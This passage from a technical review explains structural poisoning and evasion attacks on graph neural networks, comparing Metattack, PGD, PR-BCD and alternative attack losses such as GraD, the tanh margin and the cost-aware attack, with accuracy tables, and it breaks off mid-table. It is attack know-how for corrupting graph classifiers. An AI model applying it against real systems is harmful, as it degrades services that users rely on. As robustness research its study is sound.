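The simplest, which they call first-order, drops the second part of the derivative and treats the trained weights as constants. A better approximation adds up ordinary gradients along the way:

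Σₜ [λ ∇_A L_train(A, θₜ) + (1 − λ) ∇_A L_self(A, θₜ)],

where L_self is the loss on the pseudo-labels and each θₜ counts as a constant. This sum gives the direction in which the loss rose most steeply on average during training. A-Meta-Train uses λ = 1, A-Meta-Both uses λ = ½ and A-Meta-Self uses λ = 0. In a preliminary comparison A-Meta-Self did slightly worse than A-Meta-Both, so Zügner and Günnemann dropped it from the main experiment.

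For that experiment, they labelled 10% of the nodes, repeated every attack on five random splits, and trained each victim ten times per attack. The table shows the percentage of unlabelled nodes that the GCN misclassified after an attack changed 5% of the edges.

| Attack | Cora-ML | Citeseer | PolBlogs |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16.6 | 28.5 | 6.4 |
| DICE (random) | 18.0 | 28.9 | 11.2 |
| First-order | 17.2 | 28.3 | 7.8 |
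| A-Meta-Train | 21.8 | 31.9 | 11.9 |
| A-Meta-Both | 20.7 | 28.6 | 19.8 |
| Meta-Train | 22.0 | 30.3 | 16.3 |
| Meta-Self | 24.5 | 34.6 | 22.5 |
| Meta-gradient with true test labels | 21.0 | 34.2 | 25.6 |

The first-order attack has almost no effect, and on the two citation graphs it is weaker than random changes. It uses the same surrogate and greedy rule as the full attack, so nearly all of Metattack's strength seems to come from how edge changes affect the learned weights.

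When the attacker knows the true labels of the test nodes, the attack is stronger on PolBlogs, not clearly different on Citeseer, and weaker on Cora-ML. Errors in the pseudo-labels are therefore probably not what limits Meta-Self on these graphs. The choice of loss may matter more, since cross-entropy tends to direct changes toward nodes that the model already misclassifies.

Meta-Self does not lead at every budget. With 10% of the edges changed, Meta-Train caused more error on Cora-ML (37.3% against 34.5%) and PolBlogs (28.7% against 26.1%), while Meta-Self stayed well ahead on Citeseer (38.6% against 31.8%). With 1% changed, Meta-Self barely affected the citation graphs, raising the error to 17.0% on Cora-ML and 29.2% on Citeseer, but it had a larger effect on PolBlogs, where the error rose to 11.4%. Because neither variant is always stronger, running both gives a better estimate of the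 worst case.

The number of training steps has no consistent effect either. With 10 steps instead of 100, the victim's error under Meta-Self at the 5% budget fell to 29.9% on Citeseer and 17.4% on PolBlogs but rose to 29.7% on Cora-ML. The toy case suggests that a short training run underestimates how much an edge can change the weights, but an accurate gradient for the surrogate is not necessarily the best guide for attacking a different model.

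How well the damage transfers depends on the victim model. Column Networks, another kind of GNN, were affected less than the GCN, with error rising from 17.3% to 20.3% on Cora-ML. DeepWalk learns node representations from random walks and ignores features. Its error did not increase on Citeseer, but on PolBlogs it rose from 5.3% to 59.0%, worse than random guessing between the two classes.

Zügner and Günnemann also compared the GCN with a logistic regression that uses only the node features. The GCN was more accurate on the clean Citeseer graph but less accurate after the attack changed 5% of the edges, so its users would have done better to ignore the edges.

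Jin and colleagues reran Metattack in 2020 with their own splits. With a budget of 5% of the edges, the GCN's accuracy fell from 83.1% to 76.7% on Cora and from 95.8% to 73.9% on PolBlogs, much as in the original work. On Citeseer it fell by only 1.9 points, from 74.5% to 72.6%, compared with 6.1 in Zügner and Günnemann's experiments. With a budget of 25%, it fell to 38.4% on Cora and 44.3% on Citeseer. The attack works, but its strength at the standard 5% budget can vary by a factor of three on what is nominally the same graph.

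### An attacker who sees only part of the graph

All these attacks assume the attacker can see the whole graph. To relax this assumption, Zügner and Günnemann started from the labelled nodes and added random neighbours until they had 30% of all nodes. They computed the edge changes on this subgraph alone, applied them to the full graph, and trained the victim models on the result.

With knowledge of only a subgraph, the attack at a 10% rate raised the GCN's error on Cora-ML from 16.6% to 21.2%, compared with 34.5% for Meta-Self with access to the whole graph. The error of Column Networks rose from 17.3% to 20.8% on Cora-ML and from 28.3% to 31.4% on Citeseer. Zügner and Günnemann describe the increase as consistent across models and datasets, but the GCN's error on Citeseer barely changed, from 28.5% to 28.7%. Partial knowledge was enough to do some harm, but far less than the headline figures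 suggest. The subgraph also included every labelled node, which may be the most useful part to know for an attack that works through training.

### Why these changes do so much harm

Meta-Self's changes on Cora-ML break down as follows.

| | Same class | Different classes |
|---|---|---|
| Edges added | 9.4% | 71.4% |
| Edges deleted | 15.3% | 3.9% |

Nearly 87% of the changes weaken homophily, by linking nodes of different classes or separating nodes of the same class. Jin and colleagues found that most of the added edges also join nodes with very dissimilar features, a pattern that some defences use to filter them out. In their runs, deletions gradually became more common as the rate rose. On Cora, they made up 27 of 253 changes (11%) at the 5% rate and 287 of 1,268 (23%) at the 25% rate.

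A comparison with DICE shows that weaker homophily alone can't explain the damage. For each change, DICE ("delete internally, connect externally") randomly chooses whether to delete an edge within a class or add one between classes. It uses the true class of every node, including the test nodes, and every change it makes weakens homophily. Yet on Cora-ML it raised the GCN's error by 1.4 points, compared with 7.9 for Meta-Self.

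The comparison is slightly unfair to DICE, because about half of its changes are deletions. But even if only cross-class additions did harm, DICE's roughly 200 additions on Cora-ML would have caused 35 extra errors, or 0.18 per edge, while Meta-Self's roughly 285 would have caused 200, or 0.70 per edge. Meta-Self's cross-class edges would then be about four times as harmful as random ones. Zügner and Günnemann did not determine why.

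The changes work partly by spoiling what the model learns. Zügner and Günnemann ran a test with 25% of the edges in Cora-ML altered, and their full accuracy results also cover the case in which both the graph and the weights are poisoned.

| | Weights learned on the clean graph | Weights learned on the poisoned graph |
|---|---|---|
| Tested on the clean graph | 0.85 | 0.52 |
| Tested on the poisoned graph | 0.83 | 0.40 |

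The full attack lowers accuracy by 45 points, from 0.85 to 0.40. Using the poisoned weights with the clean graph lowers it by 33 points, and using the clean weights with the poisoned graph lowers it by 2. The remaining 10 points are lost only when both are poisoned, perhaps because bad weights leave more predictions near the boundary between classes, where false links can change them.

The four-paper example from the first section suggests how a false link can do this. After the new link, the averaged row of paper 1 is (0.622, 0.667), with slightly more "neuron" than "theorem". If paper 1 is a labelled theory paper, training adjusts the weights to classify rows like this one as theory. The changed weights affect every paper with a similar mix of words, including papers far away in the graph that the attacker never touched. A cross-class link between two unlabelled nodes with no labelled node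 nearby has no such influence, and random changes will often add links of this kind when only 10% of nodes have labels.

This explanation is consistent with the weakness of both DICE and the first-order attack, but it is still a conjecture. To test it, one would count how many of the changed edges lie within two hops of a labelled node, then repeat the attack with those edges excluded.

### Moving all the edges at once

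Metattack commits to one change at a time. *Topology Attack and Defense for Graph Neural Networks* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2019) instead adjusts all candidate changes together, using projected gradient descent (PGD). The method gives each node pair a number between 0 and 1, interpreted as the probability of changing that pair, and moves all the numbers along the gradient of the attack loss. After each step, it brings the numbers back within the budget using the same correction as RisKeeper, except that every change counts equally toward the budget. At the end, it draws 20 random sets of changes from these probabilities and keeps the most damaging one that stays within the budget.

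The basic form of PGD attacks a model with fixed, known weights, so it is a white-box evasion attack. At a 5% budget, it raised a GCN's error on Cora from 18.2% to 28.0%. Meta-Self raised the error to only 22.7% in the same test, as expected, because it chooses edges to disrupt training and the model was not retrained.

For victims that do retrain, Xu and colleagues proposed a min-max attack, which alternates between updating the model's weights to resist the current edge changes and updating the edge changes to make the model perform worse with its current weights. On Cora, this attack produced an error of 30.8%, compared with 29.6% for Meta-Self. On Citeseer, Meta-Self produced the higher error, 39.7% compared with 37.5%. Xu and colleagues warn that the comparison is not quite fair, because the weights came from the alternating procedure and may have been poorly trained even without an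 attack.

The min-max attack also has a theoretical weakness. It uses the weights after they have changed but never computes how an edge will change them, so it lacks the second part of the meta-gradient. In *Are Defenses for Graph Neural Networks Robust?*, Mujkanovic, Geisler and colleagues (2023) report that alternating optimisation is weaker even than computing an evasion attack and then training the victim on the resulting graph. Jin and colleagues could not get the min-max attack to converge on PolBlogs and used plain PGD there.

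By contrast, Mujkanovic and colleagues found that attacks which differentiate through training almost always beat a transferred evasion attack. Their Meta-PGD attack, which applies projected gradient descent (PGD) to meta-gradients, was often stronger than Metattack. However, a single run of Metattack, which is greedy, at a large budget also produces the attacks for all smaller budgets, whereas PGD has to start again for each one.

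### Larger graphs

Both Metattack and PGD compute a derivative for every pair of nodes. Cora-ML has about 3.9 million pairs, which a graphics card handles easily. PubMed, a citation network with 19,717 nodes, has 194 million, and Zügner and Günnemann say a graph of about this size is the largest an ordinary card can handle. On PubMed they reported results only for A-Meta-Self, an approximate attack, with 30 training steps. It raised the GCN's error from 13.8% to 16.4%, compared with 15.3% for DICE.

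The number of pairs grows with the square of the number of nodes, so better hardware helps only a little. Geisler, Schmidt and colleagues (2021) estimate in *Robustness of Graph Neural Networks at Scale* that an attack on PubMed with a full matrix takes around 20 gigabytes. The matrix alone would fill 115 gigabytes for a citation graph of 169,300 arXiv papers and 24 terabytes for a graph of 2.4 million Amazon products. Stored as a list of edges, the same two graphs take 23 megabytes and 2.5 gigabytes.

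Their solution relies on the fact that only a few of the pairs can end up in the attack. Projected randomized block coordinate descent, or PR-BCD, is PGD on a small random sample of pairs:

1. Draw a block of b node pairs at random, with b larger than the budget.
2. Take a gradient step on the change probabilities of these pairs only, and correct them to fit the budget.
3. Discard the pairs whose probability has dropped to zero, or the lowest-ranked half of the block if most are still above zero, and draw new pairs in their place.
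4. After a set number of rounds, stop drawing new pairs, fine-tune the probabilities, and sample the final changes.

Memory grows with b instead of with the total number of pairs. A greedy version, GR-BCD, flips the pairs with the largest gradients in each block until it has used up the budget.

PR-BCD never considers most node pairs. The arXiv graph has about 14 billion pairs, so with a block of one million, even replacing the whole block in each of 500 rounds would cover at most 3.5%. The attack still works, presumably because many pairs are almost equally harmful and it only has to find some of them. On Cora-ML with a 10% budget, PR-BCD lowered a GCN's accuracy from 82.7% to 64.5%, and PGD on the full matrix lowered it to 66.2%. Block size matters more on larger graphs, although extra rounds can partly make up for a small block.

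Geisler and colleagues could train a GNN on the arXiv graph and attack it in under two minutes. On the product graph, changing roughly 2% of the edges lowered accuracy to below 60%, about the level of a model that ignores edges. Large graphs are therefore no safer than small ones, at least against a white-box attacker who alters the graph after training.

An attacker can use the same sampling for poisoning. *Poisoning × Evasion* (2023) combines PR-BCD with the principle of Meta-PGD, so the gradient goes through the training steps. Sampling lets the attacker avoid working with the full matrix, but the attacker still has to keep a record of the training run.

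### Which attacks researchers use now

Researchers still usually test robustness against the 2019 attacks. *Key Principles of Graph Machine Learning* (2026) evaluates a defence against Meta-Self, DICE and PGD with a 10% budget. *RGDM* (2026) also proposes a defence and tests it against Nettack, Xu and colleagues' attack, and Metattack at rates of up to 25%. *Community detection robustness of graph neural networks* uses Metattack and Nettack. The benchmark by Ngo and colleagues includes PGD and PR-BCD among its six attacks, but only in targeted form.

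Researchers have also applied earlier attacks to systems that combine graphs with language models. *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses on Graph-aware Large Language Models (LLMs)* (2025) uses graphs poisoned by Metattack or Nettack to retrain the component that turns a node's neighbourhood into input for the language model. Ma, Wang and Yan (2026), in *Are LLM-Enhanced Graph Neural Networks Robust against Poisoning Attacks?*, ran six structural poisoning attacks, both targeted and untargeted, on 24 models that combine a language model's text features with a GNN. These models lost a smaller share of their accuracy than a baseline with simple word features. The attacker in these tests knew the graph and the texts but not the victim model.

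*Let Prompts Bridge Defense Knowledge* (2026) tests its defence against both the standard grey-box attack and a white-box attack designed for that defence. When a paper reports only "Metattack", it helps to check which variant, how many training steps and which optimiser it used. Mujkanovic and colleagues found that training the surrogate with Adam, a popular optimiser, can weaken the attack compared with plain gradient descent, and a weaker attack makes any defence look better.

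## How the attack loss wastes edge changes

Metattack chooses edge changes that raise the surrogate's cross-entropy, but the attack's goal is to increase the number of nodes that the victim misclassifies. An edge change can raise cross-entropy without creating an error, because a node's cross-entropy can keep rising without limit after the node is misclassified. With two classes, a model misclassifies a node when the probability of its correct class is below 0.5. Lowering that probability from 0.6 to 0.4 creates one new error and adds ln(0.6/0.4) = 0.41 to the cross-entropy. Lowering it from 0.1 to 0.01 for another node adds 2.30 and creates no error. If each takes one edge change, an attacker who maximises cross-entropy chooses the second and wastes the change.

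Geisler and colleagues observed this problem on large graphs, where the cross-entropy often rose while accuracy stayed the same. To see where the budget went, they attacked trained GCNs with PGD, changing 1% of the edges. They used a single layer and directed edges so that each change affected exactly one node. In several runs, accuracy fell during the first steps and then recovered almost to its original level, although the cross-entropy kept rising. On PubMed, the attack used much of its budget on nodes that the model had misclassified before the attack. The effect was weaker with more layers and undirected edges, because each change then affects many nodes, including some that are still classified correctly.

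### How much each node counts

Liu, Luo and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Reasonable Budget Allocation in Untargeted Graph Structure Attacks via Gradient Debias*, trace the waste to one factor in the gradient. Let P be the probability that the surrogate assigns to a node's label or pseudo-label. The node's cross-entropy is −ln P, and the chain rule gives

d(−ln P)/dA = −(1/P) · dP/dA.

The term dP/dA describes how each edge change would move the node's probability, and 1/P is the weight on that term. The weight is 10 for a node with P = 0.1 and 2.5 for a node with P = 0.4, so the first node counts four times as much. But the surrogate already misclassifies the first node, because the other classes share the remaining 0.9, and even with seven classes, as in Cora, at least one of them must have a probability of 0.15 or more.

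The attack adds up these gradients over all nodes and changes the edge with the highest total, so nodes with a low P strongly influence which edge it picks. Each successful change lowers P further and raises the node's weight in the total, which makes the attack more likely to target the same node again. The derivation also holds for meta-gradients, because dP/dA can include the effect of an edge on the model's trained weights.

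Liu and colleagues' remedy, GraD (for "gradient debias"), multiplies each node's loss by P, treated as a constant, which cancels the 1/P. The attacker then simply minimises

Σ Pᵢ,

the sum of the probabilities over the unlabelled nodes. They describe the resulting gradient as unweighted, since every node's expected drop in probability counts equally.

The paper's derivation stops at the probabilities. The following calculation, which is not in the paper, extends it to the class scores. With two classes, if the margin m is the difference between their scores, then P = 1/(1 + e^(−m)) and dP/dm = P(1 − P). The weight on a node's margin is therefore (1/P) · P(1 − P) = 1 − P under cross-entropy and P(1 − P) under GraD.

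For three nodes with P = 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9, cross-entropy gives weights of 0.9, 0.4 and 0.1. The misclassified node, at 0.1, still counts most, but only 2.25 times as much as the node at 0.6. With 1/P alone, it would count six times as much. The imbalance is smaller because a probability near zero hardly changes when the scores change. GraD gives weights of 0.09, 0.24 and 0.09, so the node at 0.6 counts nearly three times as much as either of the others.

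GraD's "unweighted" gradient therefore favours nodes near the decision boundary, which is probably a large part of why it works. Liu and colleagues measured the gradients and found that they were largest at middling confidence. They say this is because such nodes lie between the classes in the model's internal representation, but the softmax alone would produce the same pattern. With more than two classes, the same weights apply to the score of the correct class, but the boundary is no longer exactly at 0.5.

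### GraD in poisoning tests

Liu and colleagues compared GraD with Meta-Self as grey-box poisoning attacks. Both attacks used the linearised surrogate and pseudo-labels, with 10% of the nodes labelled. The comparison used the full citation graphs, including nodes outside the largest connected component. The table shows a GCN's test accuracy in per cent, averaged over ten runs.

| Graph | No attack | Meta-Self, 3% | GraD, 3% | Meta-Self, 5% | GraD, 5% |
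|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 81.7 | 77.9 | 75.2 | 75.8 | 71.4 |
| Cora-ML | 84.0 | 79.5 | 77.9 | 76.2 | 75.0 |
| Citeseer | 69.9 | 65.0 | 61.2 | 60.4 | 55.8 |
| PolBlogs | 95.4 | 79.4 | 74.4 | 75.8 | 69.5 |

GraD is stronger in all eight comparisons, by 3.7 points on average. (The paper's text gives 4.48, which doesn't match its table.) On Cora and PolBlogs, GraD does slightly more harm by changing 3% of edges than Meta-Self does by changing 5%. So the better loss had the same effect as about 110 extra edge changes on Cora and 330 on PolBlogs.

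The probabilities after the attack fit this explanation. Meta-Self left many nodes with very high confidence in their pseudo-labels and many with very low confidence. GraD left fewer nodes at both extremes, which suggests that it used edge changes on nodes that Meta-Self never reached instead of on nodes that had already flipped.

GraD's advantage over Meta-Self mostly holds for other victim models. Liu and colleagues also trained a GAT, which learns how much weight to give each neighbour, and GraphSAGE, which processes a node's own representation separately from its neighbours'. At a 5% rate, GraD beat Meta-Self in seven of eight comparisons, although its lead on Citeseer with the GAT was only 0.2 points, well within the error. The results were most uneven on PolBlogs, where GraD cut the GAT's accuracy to 70.8%, compared with 83.4% for Meta-Self, but Meta-Self did better against GraphSAGE,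 cutting its accuracy to 64.1%, compared with 66.0% for GraD.

GraD has no settings to tune and runs slightly faster than Meta-Self, taking 200 seconds on Cora and 385 on PolBlogs. It still gives weight to nodes that have already flipped, since a node at 0.4 has the same weight as one at 0.6. This may help a grey-box attacker, because the victim model could easily classify a node correctly when the surrogate only just misclassifies it.

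### Attacking the easiest nodes first

Geisler and colleagues worked out what properties a loss should have if the only aim is to lower accuracy. It should have no gradient on nodes that the model already misclassifies. Among correctly classified nodes, the gradient should be strongest where the margin is smallest.

Suppose four correctly classified nodes need 1, 1, 2 and 4 edge changes to flip, and the budget is four changes. An attack that starts with the easiest nodes flips three, while one that starts with the hardest flips one. Geisler and colleagues prove that the easiest-first order gives the largest possible number of errors if changes aimed at one node do not affect another and nodes with larger margins need more changes.

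The assumption about margins seems reasonable for small budgets. With a two-layer GCN on Cora-ML, a single change could flip any of the 22.9% of nodes with the lowest margins. The assumption of independence is harder to accept for poisoning, because a change that looks wasted on one node might still damage others through the learned weights. The proof is a good guide for attacks on a trained model, but only experiments can show whether the same order works for poisoning.

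### The Carlini-Wagner loss

A loss from earlier work on image classifiers already meets half of this specification. Xu and colleagues used it for attacks on graphs. If z holds the class scores and c* is the correct class, the attacker maximises

CW = min(max over c ≠ c* of z_c − z_c*, 0),

summed over the nodes. For a correctly classified node, this is minus the margin, so the attack tries to shrink the margin. Once the margin is negative, the loss is stuck at zero and its gradient disappears.

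The loss gives every correctly classified node the same weight, whether its margin is 10 or 0.1. Geisler and colleagues point out that, in the worst case, the attacker spends the entire budget on confidently classified nodes without changing any of their predictions. Ma, Ding and Mei use the same name for the plain margin without the cap at zero, a version that keeps lowering the margins of nodes that are already misclassified.

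Han and colleagues put the Carlini-Wagner loss into Meta-Self and ran it as a poisoning attack on a GCN. They don't print the formula, so it is uncertain which version they used. At a 5% rate, it lowered accuracy to 72.8% on Cora, compared with 76.6% for cross-entropy, and to 64.4% on Citeseer, compared with 71.5%. It was weaker on PolBlogs, where it left accuracy at 83.7%, compared with 77.2% for cross-entropy, and the gap grew to almost ten points at a 10% rate. This may be because nodes classified with high confidence take more changes to flip in a graph as dense as PolBlogs, so equal weights waste more of the budget on them.

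The Citeseer result may overstate the new loss's advantage, because cross-entropy lowered accuracy by only 2.5 points in Han and colleagues' runs but by 9.5 points in Liu and colleagues' runs on the full version of the graph. Attacks with the Carlini-Wagner loss also took longer, 158 seconds instead of 107 on Cora and 237 instead of 114 on PolBlogs. The formula requires no more computation than cross-entropy, so the extra time probably comes from the implementation.

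### Nodes that recover

Geisler and colleagues' own first proposal, masked cross-entropy, averages −ln P over only the nodes that the model currently classifies correctly:

MCE = −(1/|V⁺|) Σ ln Pᵢ, summed over the nodes i in V⁺,

where V⁺ is the set of those nodes. With two classes, it has both of the properties they ask for. They compared it with other losses on a trained GCN, using both PGD and a greedy attack that makes one change at a time. The table shows the accuracy on Cora-ML in per cent after changes to 10% of the edges, down from 82.7% on the clean graph.

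| Attack loss | Greedy attack | PGD |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 73.6 | 72.0 |
| Carlini-Wagner | 70.9 | 75.1 |
| Masked cross-entropy | 64.1 | 73.6 |
| Tanh margin | 65.3 | 66.2 |

Masking doubles the greedy attack's damage, from 9.1 points to 18.6. In PGD, masking does slightly worse than ordinary cross-entropy, and the Carlini-Wagner loss does even worse.

PGD fails with these losses because its budget correction lowers every candidate change's number by the same amount. Suppose one change has reached 0.50, and the model misclassifies its node whenever the number is above 0.40. The gradient is then zero, so nothing offsets the reductions. If each step subtracts 0.03, the number falls to 0.38 after four steps and the model classifies the node correctly again. The gradient then returns, the number climbs, and the cycle repeats. In one of Geisler and colleagues' runs with the Carlini-Wagner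 loss, accuracy oscillated around 70% from about the 25th step.

A greedy attack largely avoids this because it rarely reverses a change. Metattack is also greedy, but it retrains the surrogate after every change. A node that is only just misclassified could be classified correctly again when the weights shift, and a mask would return it to the loss only after that had happened.

### The tanh margin

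To stop nodes from recovering, Geisler and colleagues also tried a loss that pushes them some distance past the boundary and then lets go. The attacker maximises

−tanh(z_c* − max over c ≠ c* of z_c),

summed over the nodes. The hyperbolic tangent is steep around zero and flat on both sides, so nodes near the boundary get most of the weight, whether they are still correct or have just flipped.

The calculation for the three two-class nodes extends to all these losses. The table shows the weight on each node's margin, and only the ratios within a row matter.

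| Attack loss | P = 0.1 (misclassified) | P = 0.6 | P = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 0.90 | 0.40 | 0.10 |
| GraD | 0.09 | 0.24 | 0.09 |
| Carlini-Wagner | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Masked cross-entropy | 0 | 0.40 | 0.10 |
| Tanh margin | 0.05 | 0.85 | 0.05 |

GraD is closely related to the tanh margin. With two classes, P = ½ + ½ tanh(m/2), so GraD is a tanh loss on half the margin and spreads its weight over a wider band around the boundary than the tanh margin does.

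On Cora-ML, the tanh margin was the strongest loss for PGD against the ordinary GCN at every budget tested, and its relative advantage was largest when few changes were allowed. At a 1% budget, accuracy fell by 3.0 points with the tanh margin and 1.2 with cross-entropy. At 25%, it fell by 29.0 and 20.9 points. The tanh margin adds negligible computation. *Adversarial Training for Graph Neural Networks* (2023) uses it in all its attacks, including a greedy one.

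The loss is weak on confident nodes because it gives them very little weight. At P = 0.99, the weight is 0.0004, compared with 0.01 under cross-entropy. Liu and colleagues found that most nodes in the clean citation graphs had a confidence above 0.9, and an attacker with a large budget eventually has to flip some of them. On the arXiv graph, a loss that puts more weight on confident nodes was slightly stronger once the rate exceeded 7.5%.

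The ranking can also change when the victim has a defence. Geisler and colleagues computed edge changes against an ordinary GCN and applied them to a model that replaces the average over neighbours with something closer to a median. With PGD at a 10% rate, cross-entropy lowered that model's accuracy to 74.5% and the tanh margin lowered it to 75.8%. At 25%, the accuracies were 68.4% and 71.6%. Tests of a defence that use transferred attacks should therefore include both losses. All these results are for models with fixed weights and an attacker who knows the true labels, so they provide little direct evidence about poisoning.

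### Weighting nodes by certified size

A margin is only an indirect sign of how many changes a node can withstand. Wang, Pang and Dong (2023), in *Turning Strengths into Weaknesses*, estimate that number with a tool from the defender's side. A certificate based on randomised smoothing, which combines predictions over many randomly altered copies of the graph, guarantees that no set of up to K edge changes can alter the smoothed prediction for a node. They call K the certified perturbation size and multiply the node's loss by

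w = 1/(1 + e^(aK)).

With the default a = 1, the weight is 0.5 for K = 0, 0.27 for K = 1 and 0.007 for K = 5, so the attacker uses few edge changes on nodes that are provably hard to flip.

For poisoning, the certificate has to cover training as well. Wang and colleagues make 20 noisy copies of the graph, train a model on each, and compute K from the number of models that predict the node's label. The noise flips each node pair with a probability of 0.001. Cora has 3.1 million pairs, so each copy gains about 3,100 random links on top of the original 5,069. The certified size therefore reflects how often the models predict a node's label in a much noisier graph than the attacker would produce at the usual rates.

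They tested the weights on poisoning attacks with a large budget, 20% of the edges. The paper labels the results "attack accuracy" and defines this as the share of misclassified nodes, but the figures make sense only as the victim's accuracy. With Meta-Train, the weights lowered a GCN's accuracy from 68% to 62% on Cora, from 61% to 52% on Citeseer, and from 31% to 24% on BlogCatalog, a social network of bloggers. With Xu and colleagues' min-max attack, the weights lowered accuracy by six or seven points on each graph.

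Simpler weights gave part of this improvement. When Wang and colleagues used a node's degree in place of K, Meta-Train gained two or three points with almost no extra computation. Random weights made the attack weaker.

Han and colleagues tried the certified-size weights in Meta-Self at the more common rates. The table shows the GCN's accuracy in per cent and the running time.

| Graph | Cross-entropy, 5% | Certified size, 5% | Cross-entropy, 10% | Certified size, 10% | Time, cross-entropy | Time, certified size |
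|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 76.6 | 75.8 | 67.0 | 68.5 | 107 s | 23.5 h |
| Citeseer | 71.5 | 65.3 | 66.2 | 56.9 | 98 s | 14.7 h |
| PolBlogs | 77.2 | 78.7 | 69.7 | 70.4 | 114 s | 11.9 h |

The weights made the attack much stronger on Citeseer, where the baseline was weak, and slightly stronger on Cora at the lower rate. In the other three cases, the attack did no better or became weaker.

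A possible reason is that the formula gives a misclassified node the maximum weight of 0.5, the same as a correct node that is about to flip, because its certified size is presumably also zero. The underlying cross-entropy then still favours the misclassified node. Consistent with this, Han and colleagues found large gradients on misclassified nodes in Cora both with and without the certified-size weights. The method avoids wasting edge changes on robust nodes, but not on nodes that are already misclassified.

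The running time on Cora rose almost 800-fold. Training the extra models can't explain much of that. Han and colleagues updated the sizes after every 20 changes, so a 5% attack on Cora needs 13 rounds of 20 models, or 260 training runs, about as many as Meta-Self needs anyway. They attribute the time to computing the certified size of every node, and a faster implementation might remove most of it. Their alternative weights nodes by the classification margin, which the surrogate provides without extra computation.

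### Changes that correct a mistake

In a grey-box attack, all of these losses can also waste edge changes on nodes whose pseudo-labels are wrong. The surrogate's mistake on such a node counts as a correct prediction, so changing it improves the attacker's objective. With two classes, successfully flipping the prediction corrects the mistake and raises the victim's accuracy.

This waste is probably modest, since giving Metattack the true test labels made it clearly stronger only on PolBlogs. PolBlogs is also the only one of Zügner and Günnemann's three graphs with just two classes, so changing a wrong prediction there always corrects it.

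## The cost-aware attack loss and its results

Han and colleagues presented the cost-aware attack (CA-attack) in April 2024 at ICASSP, a signal-processing conference. It differs from Meta-Self only in that it multiplies each unlabelled node's loss by a weight before adding up the losses. The weight depends on the node's classification margin and is meant to direct edge changes to nodes that the surrogate still classifies correctly, but by a small margin. On Cora, the CA-attack did as much harm with 253 edge changes as Meta-Self did with 506.

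### How the weight works

For a node v with margin φ(v) and loss ℓ(v), the attacker maximises

Σ w(v) · ℓ(v), where w(v) = α · exp(−β · φ(v)²),

and the sum runs over the unlabelled nodes. The loss ℓ can be cross-entropy or the Carlini-Wagner loss. The exponential is 1 at the boundary between classes and falls on both sides of it, faster if β is larger. Both α and β have one value for positive margins and another for negative ones. On Cora and Citeseer, Han and colleagues set α to 4.5 for positive margins and 1 for negative ones, with β at 1 for both. On PolBlogs, α is 1 on both sides of the boundary, and β is 0.5 for positive margins and 0.1 for negative ones.

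Only the ratio of the two α values matters. Doubling both would double the score of every candidate edge change, so the attack would still pick the same one. On Cora, values of 4.5 and 1 are therefore equivalent to 1 and 0.22. On PolBlogs, where both values are 1, α has no effect.

The attack reduces to ordinary Meta-Self when β = 0 and all α values are equal, because every node then has the same weight. It uses masked cross-entropy when β = 0 and α = 0 for negative margins. The settings for Cora lie between these two, with some extra emphasis on the boundary.

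*Cost Aware Poisoning Attack against Graph Neural Networks* (Han, 2024), a master's thesis that expands on the conference paper, sets out the algorithm. The algorithm adds one step to Meta-Self. Each time the attacker has retrained the surrogate on the current graph, he computes every node's margin and uses it to calculate the node's weight. A node's weight therefore changes with its margin as the attack proceeds. With the Cora settings, a node with a margin of 0.3 has a weight of 4.1. If the next change to the graph pushes its margin to −0.1, the weight drops to 0.99, and if the margin later recovers to 0.05, the weight rises to 4.5.

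Someone who reimplements the attack should treat the weight w as a constant when differentiating, as Han does in the thesis's analysis. Otherwise the attack can increase the loss of a misclassified node by raising the probability of its correct class. For example, if the margin is in logits and there are two classes, the weighted loss of a misclassified node is 0.02 when its correct class has a probability of 0.1, and 0.78 when that probability is 0.4.

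The total loss also can't be used to track the attack's progress, because a successful change can lower it even though the attacker is trying to raise it. With the Cora settings and two classes, a node's weighted loss falls from about 3.1 to 0.7 when the node crosses the decision boundary.

Han and colleagues also leave the factor of 2 out of their budget formula, but the algorithm in the thesis includes it, which gives the full 253 changes on Cora.

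### The three nodes again

The previous section compared attack losses in a two-class problem on three nodes with correct-class probabilities of 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9. Cross-entropy weights each node's margin by 1 − P. The CA-attack multiplies this weight by w, and the result depends on how the attacker measures the margin φ. Han and colleagues define φ as a difference between logits, but all the margins in their plots lie between −1 and 1, the range of a difference between probabilities. The table gives results for both definitions.

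| Attack loss | P = 0.1 (misclassified) | P = 0.6 | P = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 0.90 | 0.40 | 0.10 |
| CA, Cora settings, probability margins | 0.47 | 1.73 | 0.24 |
| CA, Cora settings, logit margins | 0.007 | 1.53 | 0.004 |
| CA, PolBlogs settings, probability margins | 0.84 | 0.39 | 0.07 |
| CA, PolBlogs settings, logit margins | 0.56 | 0.37 | 0.009 |

With the Cora settings, the node near the boundary gets the most weight in both versions, as intended. But with probability margins, the misclassified node still gets twice as much weight as the confidently correct one. The bell shape has little effect because a probability margin can't exceed 1, so the bell shape never multiplies a node's weight by less than e⁻¹, or about 0.37. Most of the effect comes from the 4.5 to 1 preference for correctly classified nodes. With logit margins, nearly all of the effect comes from the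 bell shape, and nodes far from the boundary get almost no weight.

The PolBlogs settings hardly change how the loss weights nodes. At equal distance from the boundary, misclassified nodes still get more weight than correctly classified ones, which is the opposite of the stated aim. With probability margins, the misclassified node counts 2.2 times as much as the node at 0.6, almost exactly the same ratio as under plain cross-entropy.

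The 1 − P factor also applies to Cora, which has seven classes. In *Surrogate as Teacher*, Peng and Xu (2026) sum the absolute derivatives of a node's cross-entropy with respect to all its class scores and get 2(1 − P) for any number of classes.

### Results on the GCN

Han and colleagues tested the attack on three graphs with 10% of the nodes labelled. They ran Meta-Self with two losses, cross-entropy and Carlini-Wagner, and combined each with the CA weights and with the certified-size weights of Wang and colleagues. The table shows the GCN's mean accuracy in per cent over ten random seeds, with 95% confidence intervals. Without an attack, the GCN's accuracy was 84.61% on Cora, 73.95% on Citeseer and 95.34% on PolBlogs.

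| Graph and rate | DICE | Cross-entropy | Cross-entropy, certified size | Cross-entropy, CA | Carlini-Wagner | Carlini-Wagner, certified size | Carlini-Wagner, CA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora, 5% | 82.79 ± 0.17 | 76.56 ± 0.27 | 75.79 ± 0.34 | 66.98 ± 0.56 | 72.75 ± 0.50 | 71.40 ± 0.61 | 69.69 ± 0.64 |
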